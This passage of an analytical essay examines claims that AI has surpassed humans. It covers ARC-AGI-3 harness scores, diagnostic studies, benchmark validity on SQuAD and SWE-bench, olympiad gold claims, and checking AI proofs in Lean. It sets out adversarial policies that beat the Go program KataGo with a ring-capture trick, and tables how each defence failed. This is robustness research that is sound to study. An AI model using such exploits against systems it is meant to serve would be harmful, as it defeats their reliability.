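The Standard harness is the better choice for comparing models, because it tests them all under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this minimal interface. It has good reason to distrust elaborate harnesses. It found that a harness from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. Researchers had designed that harness around a few public games, so the improvement partly reflected their ingenuity. That objection doesn't apply well to the adapter, which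 raised Astra's score to nearly 100% across games that OpenAI was not supposed to have seen.

The 99.9% figure is more relevant for a comparison with people, because the adapter gives the model something closer to ordinary memory. The testers in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The Standard harness is much like making a person forget every thought after each move, except for a few written notes. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built its own maze solver for one game. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad, so the foundation attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

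Astra's lower score, 62.7%, is still above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester, so it doesn't show that Astra was worse than an ordinary person. The estimate was also based on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. OpenAI has the most to gain from this estimate, but it is plausible because the testers completed fewer than half of the public games they tried.

The adapter score doesn't show that Astra is better than other models. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. Strands Agents, which makes another harness, claims 99.95% with the same model. This is the vendor's own result, but if it holds up, tests with the Standard harness had missed much of what an older model could do. Live Science calls the Provider Adapter inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says that any developer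 can call the features it uses. Those features are available to anyone using OpenAI's models, but a rival has to build the equivalent for its own.

Astra still costs far more than a human tester. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game, so money and thinking time don't affect the score. The results support the claim that Astra, with its memory intact, learns these games in fewer moves than the typical person who finishes them.

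### Doctors without their reference works

In Microsoft's 2025 diagnostic study, the 21 physicians worked without search engines, reference works or language models. Microsoft banned these tools because the cases had been published and a search might have turned up the answer. But a doctor puzzled by a rare disease would normally look things up or ask a colleague, and the study did not measure how well doctors diagnose with that help.

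The doctors' score rose from 20% to 36% in the 2026 version, which allowed reference works. If the reference works account for the whole increase, the earlier ban on them had made the doctors miss more than two-fifths of the diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. The ban cannot explain the machine's remaining lead of 47 points, although the doctors still had no specialists to consult.

In a 2020 review for the *BMJ*, Myura Nagendran and colleagues found 81 non-randomized studies that compared deep learning with clinicians at reading medical images. Only nine followed patients forward in time, and six of those took place in a working clinic. The median number of experts per study was four. In 61 of the abstracts, researchers said the AI was at least comparable to the clinicians, but the reviewers judged 58 of the 81 studies to be at high risk of bias.

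Trials in working conditions tend to compare people using AI with people working without it. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two forms of breast screening. In the usual form, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI system sorted the scans by risk, only one radiologist read most of them, and the radiologists could see what the system had marked. Results published in 2025 showed that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44% fewer readings. A follow-up in 2026 found that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI group. Radiologists remained responsible for the decisions, so the trial supports using AI in screening but doesn't show that AI surpasses radiologists.

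### Whether only usefulness matters

The Swedish trial suggests a way to avoid this dispute. Perhaps we should ask whether the machine helps instead of who won. Organizers cannot equalize differences such as a model's reading speed or a person's childhood experience, and attempts to do so tend to handicap one side, as when DeepMind slowed AlphaStar down.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue for testing people and AI together. They argue that contests between a machine and a person encourage developers to build replacements for people, and leave out skills such as asking a good question or admitting uncertainty. They also cite evidence that an AI's score when tested alone is a poor guide to its usefulness. In one study, improving an AI's accuracy could make the human–AI team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict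 when the AI would be wrong. In another, people and AI together assessed systematic reviews of medical evidence more accurately than either did alone.

This is a good argument for running more trials like the Swedish one, but it can't justify a claim that a machine has surpassed humans. That claim is a comparison, and whoever makes it has to say what was compared, even if perfect equality is impossible. Kulveit and colleagues would keep solo tests, which they say answer a different question, and they accept that a self-driving car needs one. A claim that a machine is useful also requires a comparison, between people who have it and people who don't. The Swedish researchers had to count the cancers found without AI before they could say that it helped.

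When people disagree about the right conditions, a tester can report results under more than one set. Hackenburg's team did this in its persuasion study, where the AI beat the coached debaters at its normal speed and length but only matched them when limited to their speed and length. ARC Prize has adopted the same policy and will publish results from both harnesses, with the conditions labelled.

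## What a win shows about the underlying ability

People usually take a surpassing claim to be about more than a score. "AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol" becomes "machines are better than people at Go", and a high mark on the bar exam becomes a sign that a model knows the law. Written out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system scored higher than the humans on a test.
2. The test measures ability X.
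3. The system would do about as well on other instances of X.
4. Therefore the system exceeds those humans at X.

A weak human baseline, or a test setup that treats humans and the AI system unequally, casts doubt on the score itself. Even when nobody disputes the score, the test may measure something other than the claimed ability, or the system may do much worse on cases the test left out.

### Exams written for people

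Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people use it to measure. It depends on who takes the test. Law graduates who pass the bar exam can usually apply the law to a real client's problem, because people tend to acquire these skills together. Examiners can therefore test the skills that suit a written exam and infer the rest. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) argues that this inference fails for language models, and that a model's pass shows only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions.

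AI systems can have one skill but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes their intelligence as "jagged" because they can solve research-level mathematics problems and still assert that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. An examiner would assume that a research mathematician can compare two decimals. But Riemer and Peter's argument shows only that the inference from exam results to performance in legal practice needs evidence. Lawyers could supply some by reviewing a model's advice on real cases, and the model might do well.

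Riemer and Peter's main example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions released in early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7%, and about a year later Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 38.3%. Riemer and Peter attribute the rise to developers optimizing their models for the test, but a model that had learned more science would also have improved, so the rise alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The low starting point is not very informative either, because the organizers rejected every question that a leading model of the time could answer, so those models were bound to do badly.

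### Performance and competence

A test can also miss an ability that a system has. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, which explains why fluent speakers stumble over long sentences whose grammar they know. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to AI. Critics have long pointed out that a machine may match a human score without having the human ability. Firestone adds that a machine may have the ability and still fail for superficial reasons, as babies do. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a support.

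The distinction can therefore excuse machines' errors. Some image classifiers confidently label certain patterns of visual noise as a "crossword puzzle" or an "armadillo", but they have to pick a label from a fixed list and can't answer "grey bars on a swirly background". When Firestone and a colleague gave people the same restriction, the people chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict. The agreement is weak, but it makes the machine's answers look less bizarre and less like proof that it sees nothing as people do.

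Firestone also describes a failure that he thinks cannot be excused in this way. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to say whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine did little or no better than guessing. The pictures were clear, and people and machines had the same two answers to choose from. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network still did no better than chance after a million. Firestone concludes that these networks lacked the underlying ability.

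His method is to remove the obstacles that might explain a failure and see whether the failure remains. Go suits this method because both players already have the same board and legal moves.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by playing against itself, and by 2022 it was far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat it, as described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network during training, which took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training.

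The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large group of stones in a ring, and then capturing the group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

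KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang's team trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), including some of the same researchers, tested more of this training and two other defences in a follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which the adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program around a transformer, a different type of neural network. In the table, "search" is roughly the number of positions the defending program examines before each move. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the follow-up by FAR.AI, the research institute behind it.

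| Defending program | Search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on the trick | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with still more | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
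| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The table shows that every defence failed against an attacker that could adapt to it. It doesn't show how any one attack fared over time, because the researchers trained a new or improved adversary for each defence. Most of the successful attacks were variants of the ring. One adversary found a quite different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at a low level of search.

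A shortage of thinking time explains only part of KataGo's losses. It still lost 36 of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions a move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. By Firestone's method this is a gap in competence, because KataGo misjudges whether a ring of stones is safe. Tseng and colleagues say that novices can easily learn to defend against the trick.

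KataGo isn't the only program with this gap. Wang and colleagues cite another team that trained an adversary against a copy of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo. The adversary won 65% of games when the copy used a modest amount of search. Tseng's team suspects that self-play training is the cause, because a program that only plays itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

These win rates do not measure how often the current KataGo would lose. According to KataGo's training site, the project's first transformer networks, released in July 2026 and used for self-play since late August, are stronger than all its earlier networks. The failure of Tseng's transformer is a reason not to assume that the new design fixes the weakness, but that program was much weaker for the same amount of search.

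### Better on average or in the worst case

Some people concluded that KataGo had never been superhuman. One forum thread was titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Another forum post, *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"*, distinguishes programs that beat people only in normal play from programs, such as chess engines, that also beat people who hunt for their weaknesses. One reply points out that if a system fails in 5% of situations, it matters a great deal whether an opponent can steer it into those situations.

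An average win rate depends on how the opponents are chosen. Suppose KataGo beats every ordinary opponent but loses 97% of its games to anyone who knows the trick. If one opponent in a hundred knows it, KataGo still wins about 99% of its games, but if they all learn it, KataGo wins only 3%. Elo ratings can't represent this weakness either, because they rank all players on a single scale, while the actual results form a loop: KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the adversary, which beats KataGo.

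Worst-case performance alone is too strict a standard, though. By that measure no human is good at Go, since KataGo beats them all. Tseng and colleagues propose asking instead whether anyone can lure the program into game-losing blunders that a human would not make, a more useful test that KataGo fails.

KataGo is stronger than any human in ordinary play, which is all that someone who uses the program to review their games needs to know. But that description would mislead anyone who bet on KataGo against opponents with time to prepare. Wang and colleagues make the same point about automated trading, where other people also have a reason to look for the machine's mistakes.

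### What benchmarks measure

SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, gave early reason to doubt that benchmarks measure the abilities they are meant to test. In January 2018 Alibaba and Microsoft announced that their systems had passed the human score on it, and news reports said that machines now read better than people. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested 16 earlier systems after adding to each passage a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. One system correctly answered "John Elway" but changed its answer to "Jeff Dean" after they added a sentence about a quarterback of that name in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

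On altered versions of the SQuAD passages, the average score of the 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%, while people's scores fell from about 93% to 80%. The systems had apparently learned to find a sentence that looked like the question and take a likely phrase from it. This worked nearly as well as reading on the original SQuAD, so a high score there didn't show which one a system was doing.

More recent doubts concern SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A model has to change a program's code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined 138 problems that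 models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A test can reject a working solution because, for example, it looks for a function name that the problem never mentioned. If these tests accepted only the original programmer's version, a perfect programmer who had never seen that version would score at most 84%. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a score of 80.8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so faulty tests might account for most of what that model got wrong.

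OpenAI had already seen faulty tests lower a system's score. It created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software developers remove unclear problems and unfair tests from an older benchmark. The same GPT-4o model scored 16% on the older benchmark and 33% on the new one.

Leaked problems push scores up and faulty tests push them down, but the two errors don't simply cancel out. A model that has memorized the original solution can reproduce the function name that a faulty test expects, but a model that works out its own solution can't. The benchmark may therefore rank a model that has memorized solutions above one that is better at programming.

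### Whether the failures last

AI systems have often soon overcome the failures that led critics to call them brittle. A 2018 version of the reading test SQuAD added over 50,000 questions that its passages did not answer, so a system could no longer succeed just by picking the likeliest phrase. A system that scored 86% on the old version scored 66% on the new one, but within a year other systems had passed the human score on the new version too. AI systems also improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-3 within six months of its launch, even with the Standard harness.

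Even Firestone's example of a real gap did not last. In 2023 Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues reported that some transformers with broad earlier training could learn to tell "same" from "different" and apply the idea almost perfectly to unfamiliar kinds of images. Firestone had been careful to limit his conclusion to the networks that researchers had tested, but people who cited such results as evidence of what AI can't do were often less careful.

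Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and, where they could, compared each paper's model with the best one available at the time of the tests. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers didn't give test dates, so this figure relies on estimates. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and used a model with a score on the index, the gap was only 3.52 points. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, though the study doesn't show that newer models would have passed the tests that older ones failed.

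Critics can also expect too much of people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) calls judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation". Jia and Liang's human readers scored 13 points lower because of one misleading sentence. Firestone describes an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a cat until several image classifiers, each fitted with a simulated human retina, called it a dog. People who saw the picture only briefly also called it a dog.

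A strange failure does not by itself show that a system lacks an ability. Nor does a later success on the same test show that it has gained one, because the developer may have trained the system on the cases that critics published. After such training, KataGo beat the original adversary but still lost to the next one.

New cases provide better evidence, especially if people write them after the system's training has ended and test them on humans too. If the system's score falls on the new cases and the human score doesn't, the old score depended on something specific to the old cases. If both fall by the same amount, the new cases are probably just harder. The systems Jia and Liang tested lost 39 points, three times as many as the human readers lost, which is why the result counted against the systems.

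When someone might look for a system's weaknesses, researchers can also measure how much effort it takes to find a new one after each repair. A commenter on the Go thread asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that further training could remove, or an endless supply. If it had only a few, each new attack should take more effort to find than the last, until nobody could find another. The evidence so far is mixed. After the nine rounds of training, Tseng's team trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended KataGo. The adversary won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096.

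## Who certifies the result

Anyone can download the Go program KataGo and test whether opponents can still beat it using a ring of stones. Few claims that an AI has surpassed humans are this easy to check. The model may be unreleased, the test questions may be secret, or the proof may be too long to read, so most people have to trust a referee. Referees differ in what they can see and in what they gain from the verdict.

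| Referee | What it can verify | Access it needs | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant | Everything, including the prompts, the computing used and the failed attempts | None beyond what it has | Customers, investors and prestige |
| The host of a contest | The marks, under the contest's own rules | The answers; to confirm the conditions, it would also have to watch the machine work | Publicity, at some risk of overshadowing the human contestants |
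| A private evaluator | A score under stated conditions, on questions the developer has not seen | The model, often before its release | Funding, future access to models and attention for its benchmark |
| An expert community | Whether a result is correct, new and important | The full written work, and a lot of time | Credit for its members, who may also be competing with the machine |
| A mechanical proof checker | Whether a piece of code proves one exactly stated theorem | The complete code and any data it relies on | Nothing, though the people who build it gain users |

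The claimant knows the most about a result and has the most to gain from it. Levent Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 15 November 2026. He then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it, because the company was about to make news with its stock market debut, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The stock market debut is a good reason to want a check from outside Anthropic, though it has no bearing on whether the proof is correct.

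### Two gold medals in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school pupils. Contestants write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Mathematicians called coordinators mark the proofs against an official scheme.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points. That was the minimum for a gold medal, which only about 10% of the human contestants won, as Davies (2025) reported for Euronews.

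DeepMind had officially entered, and the IMO's coordinators marked its answers. OpenAI, which had not entered, ran an experimental model on the problems itself and had three former IMO medallists mark the results. A score counted only if all three agreed. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked under the contestants' rules, without tools or internet access.

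OpenAI's score was right on the boundary between gold and silver, so losing one point would have meant silver. Thang Luong, a DeepMind researcher, pointed this out and argued that nobody could claim a medal without the official marking scheme, which the organizers do not release. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* also reports his complaint that OpenAI's graders had not used it. Luong worked for OpenAI's rival, but he was right about the boundary. However, a marking scheme matters most for flawed or partial answers, and OpenAI claimed five complete ones. It also published them, so any mathematician could check them for mistakes.

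The companies also quarrelled over timing. Wei posted OpenAI's result on Saturday 19 July. The next day Harmonic, another AI company that had taken part, wrote that the IMO Board had asked the participating companies to wait until 28 July, as *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that his company had not been in touch with the IMO, but that he had spoken to one organizer, who asked OpenAI to wait until the closing ceremony was over "to respect the kids". He said it had waited. An IMO coordinator said that OpenAI had posted before the ceremony.

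DeepMind had planned to wait for the agreed date but brought its announcement forward to Monday 21 July, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (2025). Demis Hassabis, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, said DeepMind had respected the Board's original request to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. He said the organizers had since given DeepMind permission to publish.

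OpenAI had not entered, so it had not agreed to the Board's date. But it announced its verdict on its own result two days before the host's verdict became public, and Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) treated the order of the announcements as a sign of how urgently the companies were racing each other.

Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed DeepMind's 35 points but said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used, whether people had helped and whether anyone could reproduce the results. Particle.news' *Google and OpenAI Claim Unofficial Gold at Math Olympiad, Prompting Benchmarking Debate* summarizes the organizers' position as no formal endorsement. DeepMind's marks therefore had better support than OpenAI's, but the public had to rely on each company's account of the conditions under which its model worked.

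### Perfect scores in 2026

At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in Shanghai, seven of the 666 contestants earned full marks. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu, which runs the social network RedNote, said their models had too. In AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, Xiaohongshu says no language model had previously achieved a perfect score "under the IMO's official judging process". *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported the company's perfect score as a first for AI.

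The companies said they received the problems only after the contestants had finished, and that they had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu added that the rules banned human help and that the organizers graded its solutions. Infostart's *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (2026) and AFP attribute these statements to the companies, and neither quotes an organizer confirming a machine's score. The official scoreboard that AFP cites supports only the seven human results. The evidence for these two claims is therefore thinner than for DeepMind's in 2025, when the IMO's president confirmed its score by name.

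The scores are still plausible. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four other leading models and wrote on LinkedIn that all of them scored 42. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which made one of the four, so Das is not neutral. Even 42, the maximum score, would only tie a model with the seven best contestants.

### Old answers to Erdős problems

Olympiad coordinators can compare an answer with a known solution. In research nobody has a solution to compare with, so a referee has to decide whether a result is both new and correct.

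Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post. Bloom explained that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers.

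The answers were correct, so a mechanical proof checker would not have exposed the error. *Formalization of Erdős problems* describes a similar case with no AI claim, in which the mathematician Terence Tao solved Erdős problem 987 and wrote his proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, without knowing that Erdős had already solved it. Only someone who knows the literature can catch this kind of mistake. Bloom could correct OpenAI quickly because he maintained the list that Weil had misread. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but Weil had claimed a different skill for GPT-5.

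### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The claims of 2026 were much more serious. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each solution.

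OpenAI began work on 1 September 2026, after rumours that others had solved two of the problems. As many as 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model worked for about 88 hours, and turning the result into Lean code took another 17, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The agents' proof describes a fluid that starts at rest and blows up while an outside force pushes it. Clay's official problem statement allows such a force.

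OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result on a call with reporters on 8 September. Stan's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (2026) contrasted this announcement with those of OpenAI's rivals, who had published machine-checkable proofs of related results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved the same day. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* stressed that nobody had independently verified the proof. OpenAI did release its paper and code that day, with the announcement *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

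Three days later Clay said that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Clay considers a solution only if it has been in print in a qualifying publication for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

Mathematicians who tried to read the 166-page paper made little progress. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. He and others believed the proof was technically correct, in large part because of the Lean code.

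That confidence belongs to the theorem and does not automatically extend to the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show the difference with a school-level example. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

and suppose someone wants to prove that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is plainly never negative when x ≥ −1. Astra's code used the right factors, so Lean accepted it. Anyone who took this as a check of the original argument would have concluded that a wrong proof was right.

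Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. In one lemma, the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function with m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the paper and the code give different bounds for an effect of pressure and reach them by different arguments. The team says that the Lean code cannot be taken as verification of the paper, but does not say that the paper is wrong.

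Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the work, thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but the paper still needs ordinary peer review. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can be guaranteed to solve. Their argument is about all possible texts, so people can still compare one paper with its code line by line.

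A proof checker also cannot show where an idea came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked with Alpöge on closely related equations for nearly a year, and they had kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before publication, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had established that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way". Only OpenAI has access to the records needed to check this claim about its own conduct.

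### Experts chosen by the claimant

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement in September about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and their field. OpenAI responded by setting up a mathematics advisory group to help review and explain new results. Martin Hairer, one of the signatories, joined it. OpenAI said the group would have no say over the pace of its internal work in mathematics.

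On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors, according to TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Computers can check the Lean proofs quickly, but the rest need readers who know the literature in each area, as the Erdős episode showed. Mathematicians had not yet digested the one paper from September. At a Royal Society meeting later in October, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading user of Lean, complained that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

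OpenAI tried another arrangement for its next large claim. On 26 October it said that its model had solved the first half of another Millennium problem, which asks for a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, is free of contradictions. It kept the 1,147-page proof private and convened five outside physicists to assess the result. (OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed in 2025 that an expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI.)

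On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, states the right problem, and they published the code. The written proof remained unpublished, and the physicists said "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

Anyone can run the published code and compare the statement at the top with the official problem. This mostly removes what would otherwise be a serious objection, that OpenAI picked the panel. Outsiders still cannot judge whether the written argument contains new ideas or repeats steps from the physicist Tadeusz Balaban, whose 1980s work the proof builds on.

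### How far to trust a proof checker

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists them: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities used them as the criteria for certifying the Riemann proof.

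The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, posted an AI-assisted Lean proof that some number never does, without identifying one. While reviewing objections, he discovered that the same method could make Lean accept a plain falsehood, so his proof was worthless. IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) reports that the fault lay in Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that checks each step. Another researcher reported the bug on 28 July, and Lean's developers released a fix the same day.

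Running several checkers guards against such bugs, because checkers written by different people in different programming languages are unlikely to share a mistake. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's rigid, step-by-step checker works quite differently from a statistical model like Claude, so one AI is not approving another. For the Riemann proof, two of the checkers came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. The volunteers worked on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the files could not tamper with the result.

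Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without error and that its main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran these checks with Claude Code, a product of the company that employs Alpöge. That connection doesn't matter here because the verdicts came from the checking programs rather than from Claude, Sutherland published his files, and dozens of other people compiled the code and got an identical export.

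Human referees have sometimes had to settle for less than certainty. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of twelve referees said they were "99%" sure it was correct. Hales then started a project to check it by computer, which finished in 2014. Maynard was 98 or 99% certain of Alpöge's proof within days, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports, although no person had read it all. As expected under Clay's two-year rule, its website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

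Checkers also need all the files behind a result. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can blow up with no outside force, which would go further than OpenAI's result. They had not yet released the numerical data behind a key step, so outsiders could not fully check the claim.

### Private evaluators and their funders

Few AI abilities come with a proof that a computer can check. For coding, abstract puzzles or long office tasks, the public relies on private evaluators. ARC Prize, Epoch AI and METR are among the most often cited, and all three are non-profits that depend on AI companies for access to models.

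Epoch has faced the hardest questions about its independence. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. OpenAI owned the 300 problems and had access to their statements and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold.

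Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted Epoch should have been more open. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around o3's launch, and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept that promise. The solutions withheld from OpenAI were a better safeguard, because they let Epoch compare a model's results on problems whose answers OpenAI had seen with its results on the rest.

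Epoch's later conduct is better evidence of its independence than its assurances are. In April 2025 it tested the public version of OpenAI's o3 and reported a score of about 10%, an embarrassing figure for OpenAI, which had funded Epoch's benchmark. The score did not show that OpenAI had cheated, since the company's own test had used a different version of the model, probably more computing, and possibly a different selection of problems. Epoch also looked for money elsewhere, and the charity Open Philanthropy paid for the human competition on FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI.

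Independent referees can still make mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected edition of the benchmark's hardest tier, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The new edition kept 43 of the tier's original 50 problems. Some of the scores that companies had announced in the previous year and a half were therefore based partly on faulty questions.

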